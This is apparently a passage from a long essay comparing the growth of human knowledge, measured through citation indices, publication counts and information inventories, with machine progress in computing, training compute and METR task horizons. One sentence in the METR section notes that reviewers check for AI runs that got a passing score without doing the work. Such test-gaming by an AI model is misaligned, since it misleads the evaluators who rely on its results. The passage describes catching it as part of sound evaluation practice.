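The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each paper a volume, which is the number of papers that cite it plus a share of the volume of each of those papers. A paper with five references passes a fifth of its volume to each.
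2. For each of a paper's references, calculate −(V / dW) · log₂(V / dU), where V is the paper's own volume, U is the volume of the cited paper, d is the number of references and W is the total volume of the network. The sum over all the references is the paper's KQI.
3. Add up the KQIs of all papers.

Suppose papers B and C cite A, and papers D and E cite B. The volumes are 4 for A, 2 for B and zero for the rest, and the total volume is 4. Only B contributes, adding −(2/4) · log₂(2/4), or half a bit. If all four had cited A directly, the network would contain zero bits. A paper contributes by passing ideas from earlier papers to later ones.

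The number of publications grew exponentially, but the KQI rose in nearly a straight line. The KQI series starts in 1920 for publications and 1990 for patents because citations were too sparse before then. Kang and colleagues fitted a linear and an exponential curve to the first 70% of each series and tested the forecasts on the rest. The straight line did better on R² and on two criteria that penalize extra parameters. The result was the same for patents, 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects.

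They also found that 9% of publications accounted for 91% of the total, and that the average new paper added less and less. The second finding is not independent evidence, because the average contribution has to fall if the total grows linearly while the number of papers grows exponentially.

Their comparison included only two curves and put the exponential at a disadvantage. They fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the data, which keeps percentage errors small, but then judged it by absolute errors on the original scale. In Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024), the physicist Xiangyi Meng, who was not involved in the study, called the result surprising and suggested that the true curve might be a polynomial close to a straight line.

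The lines within disciplines also bend where growth switches from one steady rate to another. Kang and colleagues link these bends to major breakthroughs and think they explain why people believe in exponential growth. But fitting straight segments to an exponential curve also produces a series of segments, each steeper than the last.

### Does the formula produce the straight line?

Entropy in bits often rises with the logarithm of the number of items. Identifying one item among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one among a million takes about 20. If the KQI behaves the same way, it will rise in a straight line as the literature grows exponentially, whatever the papers contain.

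Two artificial literatures provide a check. In the first, each paper cites one earlier paper and is cited by two later ones, so the network branches like a family tree. In the second, each paper cites the two papers published just before it.

| Papers | KQI of the branching literature, in bits | KQI of the consecutive literature, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 4.7 | about 43 |
| 1,023 | 7.7 | about 340 |
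| 1,048,575 | 17.6 | about 350,000 |

In the branching literature, doubling the number of papers adds about one bit to the KQI, so exponential growth in papers produces linear growth in the KQI. In the consecutive literature, the KQI grows in proportion to the number of papers. The linear growth therefore depends on the shape of the network as well as the definition of the KQI. The table also raises doubts about the measure, since few people would say that authors who read only the last two papers know 20,000 times as much as authors who build on ideas in many directions.

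Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in an earlier version of the study, *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time*, by calculating the KQI of computer-generated networks. In one type, any two papers had the same chance of being linked, and in another, new papers tended to cite papers that already had many links. In both, the KQI rose linearly as the number of papers grew exponentially. In very regular networks, it rose much faster.

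Wang and colleagues concluded that the straight line comes from a universal pattern in real networks, not from the design of the index. But their simulated papers, which have no content and cite one another by chance, produce the same line as real science. The line may therefore describe how citation networks grow, and it can't by itself show how fast people learn.

The patent data are the best evidence against this objection. Wang and colleagues report that the number of patents grew much more slowly than the number of publications, close to linearly, but the KQI of patents still rose linearly. If KQI depended only on the logarithm of the number of patents, its growth would have slowed. The structure of patent citations must also have changed, though more thorough citing could explain that as easily as better inventions.

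### Sixty-one conjectures and an encyclopedia

Kang and colleagues looked for support outside citation networks. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and measured the time from each conjecture to its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem took 357 years, and the epsilon conjecture, which helped prove it, took three. They averaged the times for each year with at least one proof, which gave 32 data points, and found no significant trend in four statistical tests. They concluded that knowledge had grown at a steady pace.

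With so few and such scattered points, the tests could easily miss a real trend. The three conjectures proved in 1994 took an average of 136 years to prove, almost entirely because of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list also leaves out conjectures that are still open or turned out to be false. More importantly, the tests measure how long conjectures wait for a proof, not how many are proved each year. If mathematicians proved ten times as many conjectures each year, after the same average wait, the tests would show no change.

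Counting proofs is more direct. The list contains about ten proofs from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, about twenty from the 2000s and about ten from the 2010s. That looks closer to steady output than to exponential growth. But the count is based on a Wikipedia list that favors famous problems, and a conjecture needs time to become famous.

*Growth Rates of Knowledge* (Zhang, 2022) found nearly linear growth in several other counts. Since 2006, the number of English Wikipedia articles has grown slightly slower than linearly, while the number of research fields in a large academic database has grown slightly faster. The paper also cites the information scientist Staša Milojević, who counted new phrases in paper titles and found roughly linear growth. Wikipedia's growth may reflect the number of volunteers more than the growth of knowledge, because volunteers have limited time to write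 articles. Still, the agreement among these different counts is better evidence than the KQI alone.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that new papers and patents were less and less likely to push older work aside. They used the CD index, which compares three groups of later papers: i papers cite only the paper in question, j papers cite both it and its references, and k papers cite only the references. The index is

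CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

If ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite only its references and five cite both, the index is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. The index ranges from −1, for a paper that strengthens the work it builds on, to 1, for a paper that replaces that work.

Across 45 million papers, average disruptiveness fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and it also fell sharply across 3.9 million patents. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant. This is close to what Rescher described, a steady number of important results among a rapidly growing total.

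Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty data had produced the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite those references, so j and k are both zero and the index is 1. Such records were more common among older papers. Suppose 10% of one year's papers have no recorded references and all the others score zero. The average is 0.10. If the share falls to 1% in a later year, the average falls to 0.01, a drop of 90%, although papers have not become less disruptive.

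Holst and colleagues found that most of these papers do have references, which the databases had failed to record. A plotting error had hidden the papers from the published charts of the index, but they remained in the calculations. When Holst's team shuffled the citations at random and kept the faulty records, they got the same decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline persists when they leave those records out.

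The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and so is the index. Zhang compared the 1.2 million papers the index rates most disruptive with 1.2 million that Wikipedia cites. The papers cited by Wikipedia were two to three times as likely to be among the most cited, which suggests to him that the index misses much important work. Funk also co-wrote the KQI study, which uses the CD index to link bends in the KQI to breakthroughs. That study leaves out papers without references, so Holst's objection doesn't apply to it directly.

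### Felten's chess argument

Felten found the same mismatch between effort and results in computer chess. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he charted the strength of chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year and the algorithms had improved at a similar rate, but the programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year for more than 30 years.

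He used the chart to argue against the idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". If designing machines resembles chess, exponentially growing intelligence would bring only linear improvement in design. He worked out a case in which the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the intelligence already reached, so that intelligence grows like T log T, where T is time. This is only slightly faster than linear growth. He admitted that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess in this way.

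Readers objected that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, a point Ord also makes. A player with a lead of D points should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The ratio of points won to points lost is then 10^(D/400), so every 100 points multiply it by 1.78. The table follows a program that gains 50 points a year against an opponent that never improves.

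| Year | Elo lead | Average score per game | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 16 | 800 | 99% | 100 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

In the table, the program's progress is a straight line when measured in Elo points and an exponential when measured by the ratio of points. When measured by average score, it is the upper half of an S-curve, because the score levels off at 100%. A writer could use this one program to illustrate steady gains, explosive growth or saturation.

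Felten accepted the mathematics in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), where he called the exponential version "ExpElo" and pointed out that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse. He defended Elo as the more natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width, 200 points each. These reasons show that equal Elo steps are convenient for ranking people, but not that each step is an equal increase in intelligence.

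One commenter argued that chess results only rank players, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of pictures a program misidentifies.

Part of his argument still holds after the change of scale. At 60% growth a year, computing power doubles every 18 months, and in that time a program gained about 75 Elo points. If the ratio of points won to points lost had grown in proportion to computing power, each doubling would have added 120 Elo points. The actual gain was smaller, even with better algorithms, so returns diminished on the exponential scale too. But they diminished much less than the straight line of Elo ratings suggests, because the ratio still grew exponentially.

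Felten also expected the line to level off soon in either unit, because no program can play better than perfectly. He reasoned that a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves, in games of 50 moves, errs about once every two games. If such a player draws the error-free half of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, it scores 25%, which puts it less than 200 points behind. (If the mistakes fall at random, 61% of its games are free of errors, and the gap is at most about 145 points.)

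The computer scientist Ken Regan had estimated the rating of perfect play at about 3,600. Stockfish was then at about 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps at 3,500, so at 50 points a year only a few years of growth remained. Top programs now draw so many games from the normal starting position that tournament organizers use lopsided openings to separate them. This supports Felten's forecast of a ceiling in chess, where every position has a best possible result. Chip design and drug discovery have no known ceiling of this kind.

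## The data on the growth of human knowledge

The data on human knowledge in these comparisons mostly come from counting documents. Even the KQI starts from papers and their citations. Researchers have counted library books, journals, abstracts, papers and bits, and their results differ more than the smooth lines on the charts suggest. Estimates of how long the scientific literature takes to double range from 9 to 24 years for overlapping periods since the Second World War.

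### Rider's library shelves

In *The Scholar and the Future of the Research Library* (1944), Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University in Connecticut, reported that large American university libraries had doubled their holdings about every 16 years for more than a century. In 1938, Yale had 2,748,000 volumes on 80 miles of shelves. According to Time's *Book on a Card*, another century at that pace would bring Yale to 200 million volumes and 6,000 miles of shelves. The arithmetic is right, because a century contains 6.25 doublings, which multiply a collection by about 76.

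However, the 16-year doubling time came from ten universities founded before 1849. The libraries of Rider's ten men's colleges took 22 years to double, and those of ten younger universities took only 9.5. A new library starts empty and grows quickly while it buys books that older libraries already own, so its growth is a poor measure of how fast people write new books.

Axford, in *Rider Revisited*, checked Rider's rule against the 25 university libraries that held more than a million volumes by 1960. Doubling times ranged from 9.3 years at UCLA (1932–1946) to 43.7 years at Yale (1946–1960), the library Rider had used as his example. Yale now has roughly 15 million volumes, whereas Rider's projection passed 100 million in 2021.

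### Price's journals and abstracts

Price counted journals, which avoids counting the same book once for every library that buys it. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he put the number of scientific journals at about 10 in 1750, 100 in 1800, 1,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1900. Tenfold growth every 50 years is 4.7% a year, or a doubling every 15 years.

By about 1830 there were some 300 journals, too many for anyone to follow, and publishers began to issue journals of abstracts, which summarize papers from other journals. The number of abstract journals grew at the same rate. Price also plotted running totals of the abstracts in several sciences, and these too doubled about every 15 years.

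The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Price's count includes journals that had closed, and his figure for 1900 is more than a hundred times Baker and colleagues' count of mainstream journals, which grew more slowly than his after 1900. The number of abstracts rises when an abstracting service hires more staff and covers more foreign journals, even if scientists publish no more than before.

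### Four databases and one curve

Bornmann and colleagues used four databases of publications, all with data up to 2018. Dimensions starts in 1665, Microsoft Academic in 1800, Scopus in 1861 and Web of Science in 1900. To fit one model to all four, they treated the years before each database begins as missing data and estimated the missing values from the databases that cover those years. They made five estimates of each value, fitted the model to each of the five completed data sets and averaged the results.

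About 40% of the points since 1670 are estimates rather than counts. Before 1800, three of the four lines are entirely estimates, and all the evidence comes from Dimensions. The team warn that the results are less certain for earlier years.

Bornmann and colleagues calculated their overall growth rate of 4.10% a year by fitting a single exponential to the whole period, but a line with three bends fits far better. In their supplement, they date the bends to 1809, 1881 and 1952.

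| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1670–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | Early modern physics, before industrialization |
| 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | Industrial Revolution |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | Two long depressions and two world wars |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | Postwar expansion |

The literature grew by a factor of about 960,000 over the four periods. Its growth rate was not 4.1% in any of them. In the most recent it was 5.08%, about one percentage point higher, so that is the better rate for comparing present-day science with present-day computing. The rate for the first period is very uncertain. Within two standard errors, its doubling time ranges from 16 to 50 years, compared with 12 to 16 years for the last period.

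The team fitted the physical and technical sciences separately, and two of the results look wrong. The fit gives 25% annual growth in the literature between 1793 and 1809, which the team says it cannot explain. For 1936 to 1943, the supplement lists a negative slope, although a running total can't shrink. The minus sign may be a misprint, because the doubling time printed beside it, 24.5 years, would fit a positive slope of the same size.

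### What running totals conceal

All these growth rates come from running totals, which can seem to grow exponentially even when yearly output is constant. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers every year. The total is 50,000 after 50 years and 100,000 after 100. An exponential fitted to the total over the second 50 years has an R² of 0.99 and a growth rate of 1.4% a year.

A running total also responds slowly to change, so someone watching only the total could miss a slowdown in output growth for decades. If output has long grown by 5% a year and that growth slows to 3%, the total still grows by 4.3% in the tenth year after the change and 3.9% in the twentieth.

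Starting a database from zero causes the opposite error. If output grows by 4% a year, the database's total grows by 22% in the sixth year and still grows by 7% a year after twenty years. Bornmann and colleagues dropped the first five years of each series because growth in those years looked artificial, but the effect lasts much longer.

They report an R² above 0.99 and conclude that they can ignore correlation between one year's error and the next. But each total includes all the earlier ones, so errors carry over from year to year. The long time span also makes the fit look better than it is. When a quantity grows almost a million-fold, a curve can be wrong by a fifth in a typical year and still have an R² of 0.998. The best model for all publications has errors of about that size, equivalent to nearly four years of growth at the recent rate.

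The million-fold growth itself is in no doubt. The R² just can't show whether growth within each period was steady.

### The test against the S-curve

Bornmann and colleagues also tested whether science had followed a single S-curve, as Price's forecast of saturation suggests. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which, like the Akaike criterion, penalizes extra parameters and gives better models lower scores.

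| Publications | One exponential | One logistic curve | Best line with bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,019 | 2,206 | −550 |
| Life sciences | 2,693 | 2,724 | −316 |
| Physical and technical sciences | 3,346 | 3,331 | 12 |

The exponential curve fit the data better than the logistic curve for all publications and for the life sciences. The logistic curve fit slightly better for the physical and technical sciences, though the team reject it in general. The lines with bends fit much better than either single curve.

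The logistic curve scored 188 points worse than the exponential, which is odd because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential. It should be able to match the exponential's fit and score worse only by the penalty for one extra parameter, about 7 points. It also fit worse in a simpler comparison for British publications, where its average squared error was 0.195 against 0.152 for the exponential. Either the team restricted the ceiling in some way or their software stopped before it found the best logistic curve.

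Even without this problem, the test would be weak evidence about Price's prediction. It fits one S-curve to 350 years of data, whereas he expected the curve to bend after 1950. The team did not fit an S-curve to the last period alone because they thought a succession of S-curves implausible.

### Other ways to count papers

Yearly output, however, shows growth slowing in the mid-1970s. In *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, Milojević found that the number of papers in Web of Science doubled every 9 years (8% annual growth) from the end of World War II to the mid-1970s, and every 15 years (4.7%) after that. Bornmann and colleagues found no change in growth rate after 1952. Their use of running totals may have smoothed out the slowdown, but they also used three other databases.

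In 2015, Bornmann and colleagues used yearly counts from Web of Science for 1980 to 2012 and found growth of only about 3% a year, or a doubling every 24 years. This is well below Milojević's figure, which came from the same database and covered much the same years. The two studies may have included different parts of the database, which has added conference papers, books and further journals to its original collection.

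The 2015 study also counted the works that papers cite, by year of publication. This method reaches back to 1650 without a database of early papers. By this measure, the literature grew by about 8% a year from the interwar period to the start of the twenty-first century. But as the study acknowledges, scientists mostly cite recent work, which makes the older literature look smaller than it was and growth look faster.

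More papers might mean that scientists work faster, or that there are more scientists. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière examined this in 2016 using the publication records of over 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After dividing the credit for each paper among its co-authors, they found that scientists had not become more productive, and in most cases had become less so. The number of papers therefore largely reflects the number of researchers, so it is a better proxy for research effort than for knowledge.

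Milojević tried to measure the range of ideas instead. She took samples of about 3,000 article titles, each sample containing 10,000 phrases such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy", and counted the distinct phrases. Because every sample is the same size, a larger literature does not automatically score higher. Her measure rose roughly in a straight line through the twentieth century, then slowed or stalled from 2004 to 2020. Physics, astronomy and biology kept expanding, while medicine has narrowed since about 2009.

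Her result is good evidence that papers have multiplied faster than topics. It is weaker evidence that knowledge grows linearly, because the score can't exceed 10,000 and so couldn't grow exponentially for long even if knowledge did.

### Papers written with AI

The 2021 study's data end in 2018, before researchers could ask a language model to draft a paper. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models helped write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, based on words such as "delves" that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared.

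In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) measured how writing with AI affected scientists' output. They examined about two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, and used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with AI. On arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, authors who began using AI then posted about a third more papers than comparable authors who had not. On servers for biology and the social sciences, the increase was more than 50%.

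Some of those authors may have been about to publish more anyway. The gains were largest for researchers in Asia, many of whom write in a second language, so part of the increase is probably real research that they would otherwise have written up later or not at all.

Other papers seem to add little. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Tulsi Suchak and colleagues studied papers that use a large public US health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and companies that sell ready-made papers are behind the rise, but can't show which papers involved either.

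*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers AI as a research tool, including methods much older than chatbots. In a sample of 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the papers that used AI covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. If this pattern continues, the number of papers will grow faster than the range of ideas in them.

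In a rough calculation, if half of all scientists adopt AI-assisted writing and each then writes a third more papers, yearly output rises by a sixth, equal to about three years of normal growth. The running total grows only slightly faster, by 5.9% instead of 5.1% in the first year. A single jump of this kind would not change the long-run slope of the line for human knowledge. But if better tools kept raising output per scientist, the line would get steeper partly because machines were doing the writing, and it would no longer reflect human work alone.

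### Counting bits instead of papers

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) describes an inventory of 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. Hilbert and López used more than 1,100 sources and multiplied the number of devices in the world by the performance of each. The yearly growth rates given earlier for storage (23%), two-way telecommunication (28%) and general-purpose computing (58%) come from this inventory, which covers 1986 to 2007. In slightly revised data, storage grew by 25% a year and computing by 61%. Broadcasting grew by only 6% or 7% a year, about as fast as the world economy.

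These averages use data from only 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, because figures on how people compressed their files were too scarce to cover more years. The four years give three intervals of growth, which Hilbert and López consider the minimum for judging the shape of a curve.

Hilbert and López measured storage and communication in "optimally compressed" bits, converting everything to the size it would have had under the best compression available in 2007. Most files take up more bits than their information requires, because much of their content is predictable. In a film, for example, one frame usually looks almost the same as the next, so a program can store just the differences.

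For example, a megabyte of disk space filled with video in 1986 counts as 0.017 megabytes, because the video would have been uncompressed and the best method of 2007 could shrink it 60-fold. By 1993 ordinary video was already compressed 20-fold, so the same disk space counts as 0.33 megabytes. It counts as 0.45 in 2000 and as a full megabyte in 2007. Without this correction, the inventory would include the growth of hardware but not the extra information that better compression fit on each device. Better compression also tripled the information that an internet connection of fixed speed carried between 1986 and 2007, an increase of 5.4% a year.

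Bits make different media comparable, but they have little to do with knowledge. Hilbert and López estimate that a word spoken on the telephone carries about 750 times as many bits as a written one, because the sound also conveys pitch, speed and tone. Reading a paper aloud over the phone therefore transmits hundreds of times as many bits as emailing the text, but the listener learns no more science than the reader.

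### Four exabytes or 1,200

A team at Berkeley led by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian estimated that the world produced about 4 exabytes (4 billion gigabytes) of unique information in 2000. Hilbert and López's total for the same year is about 1,200 exabytes. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) explains that the 300-fold gap comes from what each team chose to count.

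The Berkeley team tried to count each original once, while Hilbert and López counted every copy. Their total of 1,200 exabytes also adds 54 exabytes of storage capacity to the 1,150 exabytes that people received through broadcasts and networks during the year. The sum has no clear meaning because it mixes a stock with a flow.

Television accounts for most of the difference. The Berkeley team estimated that the world's stations made 31 million hours of original programs in 2002, or 0.069 exabytes. Hilbert and López estimated that 1.6 billion television sets displayed 1,113 exabytes in 2000, about 16,000 times as much. Both figures can be right because millions of people watch the same program.

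The total for a single technology depends on what is counted. If every internet connection had run at its advertised speed around the clock throughout 2007, the network would have carried 13,600 exabytes. Counting only the 1.6 hours a day that people said they spent online gives 907 exabytes, and the traffic that crossed the main network was about 68 exabytes. Storage has a similar problem, because Hilbert and López had no data on how full the world's disks were and included empty space in their total.

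The growth rates also depend on how information is defined. Roger Bohn and James Short estimated that the hours Americans spent taking in information outside work grew by 2.6% a year from 1980 to 2008, while the number of bytes they consumed grew by 5.4% a year. Of all these figures, the hours come closest to measuring what people can absorb, and they grew far more slowly than the capacity of the machines. Storage and telecommunication figures measure how much information people can keep or send, so they belong on a chart with the machines rather than with human knowledge.

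### The claim that knowledge doubles every 12 hours

Many articles and talks claim that human knowledge now doubles every year or so and will soon double every 12 hours. A popular source for this claim is David Russell Schilling's *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2013), on the website Industry Tap. Schilling credits the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller with a "Knowledge Doubling Curve", which writers usually trace to Fuller's book *Critical Path* (1981). On this curve, knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War.

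The publication data do not follow that curve. Scientific literature doubled every 12.6 years for most of the nineteenth century, then took longer to double in the period that included both world wars. Since 1952 it has doubled every 14 years, which is slower than during the Industrial Revolution.

Schilling attributes the 12-hour figure to IBM. It probably comes from *The toxic terabyte*, a 2006 IBM paper on data storage, which forecast that by 2010 the world's information base would double every 11 hours. The forecast was about data held on computers, including copies, logs and backups, but later writers turned it into a claim about knowledge.

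Even data could not have doubled every 11 hours. Hilbert and López put the world's storage capacity in 2007 at 309 exabytes, or about 2.5 × 10^21 bits. If that capacity doubled every 11 hours, the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, after 195 doublings, or 89 days. Storage capacity actually doubled about every 2.8 years between 2000 and 2007.

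The physician Peter Densen's *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education* (2011) gave the doubling time of medical knowledge as 50 years in 1950, 7 years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 73 days for 2020. A quantity that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year. Bornmann and colleagues found that the life-science literature has grown by 4.8% a year since about 1940, doubling every 14.8 years.

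### The measures side by side

Some of the studies give only a growth rate and others only a doubling time. In both cases, the table includes the missing figure, calculated with the doubling-time formula.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library volumes, older US universities | 1831–1938 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Library volumes, Yale | 1946–1960 | 1.6% | 44 years |
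| Journals ever founded | 1750–1900 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Publications, running total | 1670–2018 | 4.1% | 17 years |
| Publications, running total | 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Papers per year, Web of Science (Milojević) | 1945 to mid-1970s | 8.0% | 9 years |
| Papers per year, Web of Science (Milojević) | Mid-1970s to 2020 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Papers per year, Web of Science (2015 study) | 1980–2012 | 3.0% | 24 years |
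| Cited works, by year of publication | Interwar period to about 2000 | 8% | 9 years |
| Hours of information consumed, US | 1980–2008 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Bytes of information consumed, US | 1980–2008 | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Broadcasting, compressed bits | 1986–2007 | 6% | 12 years |
| Storage capacity, compressed bits | 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Two-way telecommunication, compressed bits | 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years |
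| General-purpose computing, instructions per second | 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years |

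## The data on machine progress

Hilbert and López's inventory of computing covers only 21 years and counts instructions regardless of what they accomplish. An older series goes back to clerks adding columns with a pencil, and newer ones score what AI systems can do. Ability is harder to measure than operations or dollars because it has no agreed unit, and the unit chosen largely determines whether the line for machine progress looks steady or explosive.

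### From pencil and paper to 2006

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares hand calculation with modern computers on the same scale, using data on 253 devices. A speed of 1 is that of a person who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and about 80 seconds to multiply them.

Nordhaus linked several tests because no single one suits both a clerk and a desktop computer. He rated the earliest machines by how fast they added. For computers from World War II to about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory, word length (how many digits the machine handles at once) and the time spent on input and output. For later machines he used benchmark programs, which by 2000 included chess, image recognition and quantum physics.

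The gains were small for almost a century. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs said its adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion still won four of five events against the US Army's most expert calculator operator in Japan.

But between 1850 and 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold. The amount of computing a dollar could buy, after inflation, rose 7 trillion-fold. The amount an hour's wages could buy rose even more, 73 trillion-fold, because wages grew faster than prices. His estimates for computing per dollar show that nearly all of this growth came after 1945.

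| Period | Slope per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 84% | 14 months |

Nordhaus states growth rates as slopes on the logarithmic chart, so his average of 45% a year since 1945 equals 57% compounded annually. Compounding 45% annually for 60 years gives a total about 110 times too small.

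A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it can't rule out neighboring years. The slope before the break is smaller than its margin of error, so the data are consistent with no growth at all. The early data are rough. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940, considered the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and saw estimates that differed by a factor of three. The break is still real, because a threefold error spread over 90 years changes yearly growth by only 1.2 percentage points.

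In Nordhaus's series, computing per dollar is almost flat at first, then suddenly starts growing rapidly. Growth slows for three decades and then abruptly speeds up again. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's drawing of the same history as one smoothly accelerating curve. The fastest decade also came in the middle of the microprocessor era, without the change of technology that Kurzweil expects to keep growth going. But growth was faster after 1985 than after 1945, which supports Kurzweil's claim that progress accelerates. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in between.

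### Does the chained index drift?

Errors could accumulate in a series that chains several tests together to cover a trillionfold range. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run simple arithmetic on a Dell computer, which did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. One of his formulas converts those times into a rating 470 billion times that of a person. The chained index gives 410 billion, so the two methods agree to within about 15%.

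The agreement is weaker evidence about raw speed than it seems. By Nordhaus's figures for a person, the Dell adds 22 billion times faster and multiplies 130 billion times faster. The formula assumes seven additions for every multiplication, which gives an average of 46 billion. Its extra credit for memory and word length adds another factor of ten. Arithmetic speed alone therefore accounts for about eleven of the roughly twelve powers of ten in the total.

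The slope depends much more on what counts as the product. Official US price data for 1990 to 2004 imply that a dollar bought 19% more computer each year, while Nordhaus's figures for 1990 to 2002 show it buying 78% more computing power a year. Part of the gap arises because computer buyers also pay for disks, screens, software and a case. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor. Neither figure is wrong, but Nordhaus's is the right one for a chart of computing power.

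### Training compute and the money behind it

For AI, the most common hardware measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The interval is narrow in doubling times, at 4.6 to 6 months, but over five years it compounds to a total increase of between 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

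Most of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Their product, 5.2, is close to the yearly growth in compute. Spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so training compute is a poor measure of how fast hardware improves. Chip performance per dollar is a better one, and its growth rate is well within the range of Nordhaus's postwar decades. That growth has come in spurts, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024, then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

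Better algorithms add to this. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing developers need to get the same result. If a model matches one from two years earlier with a ninth of the training compute, efficiency has tripled each year. Because the two models are equally able, this comparison doesn't depend on how the points on a scale of ability are spaced.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain than those for compute. Epoch AI's trends page lists software efficiency among the causes of AI progress but gives no rate for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute grows tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that actual compute grows fivefold. Dividing the first by the second implies that algorithms improve by a factor of two a year, or 1.7 to 2.5 across the 90% interval of Epoch AI's estimate.

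*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different figure. It reports that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem halves in size every three months, a 16-fold improvement each year. Developers can, however, get the same performance from a smaller model by training it on more text, so a smaller model takes less compute to run but not necessarily less to train. A chart that multiplies training compute by "algorithmic progress" can rise tenfold or 80-fold a year, depending on which of these figures its maker uses.

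### How METR builds a time horizon

Compute is what goes into a model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tries to measure what comes out, by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. Its researchers introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Length means the time a skilled person needs, and the AI system itself may finish much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

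1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks. METR averages their times on successful attempts, using the geometric mean, and relies on expert estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it got a passing score without doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

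The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and a sets the steepness. If h is 60 minutes and a is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average over widely varying tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

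| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
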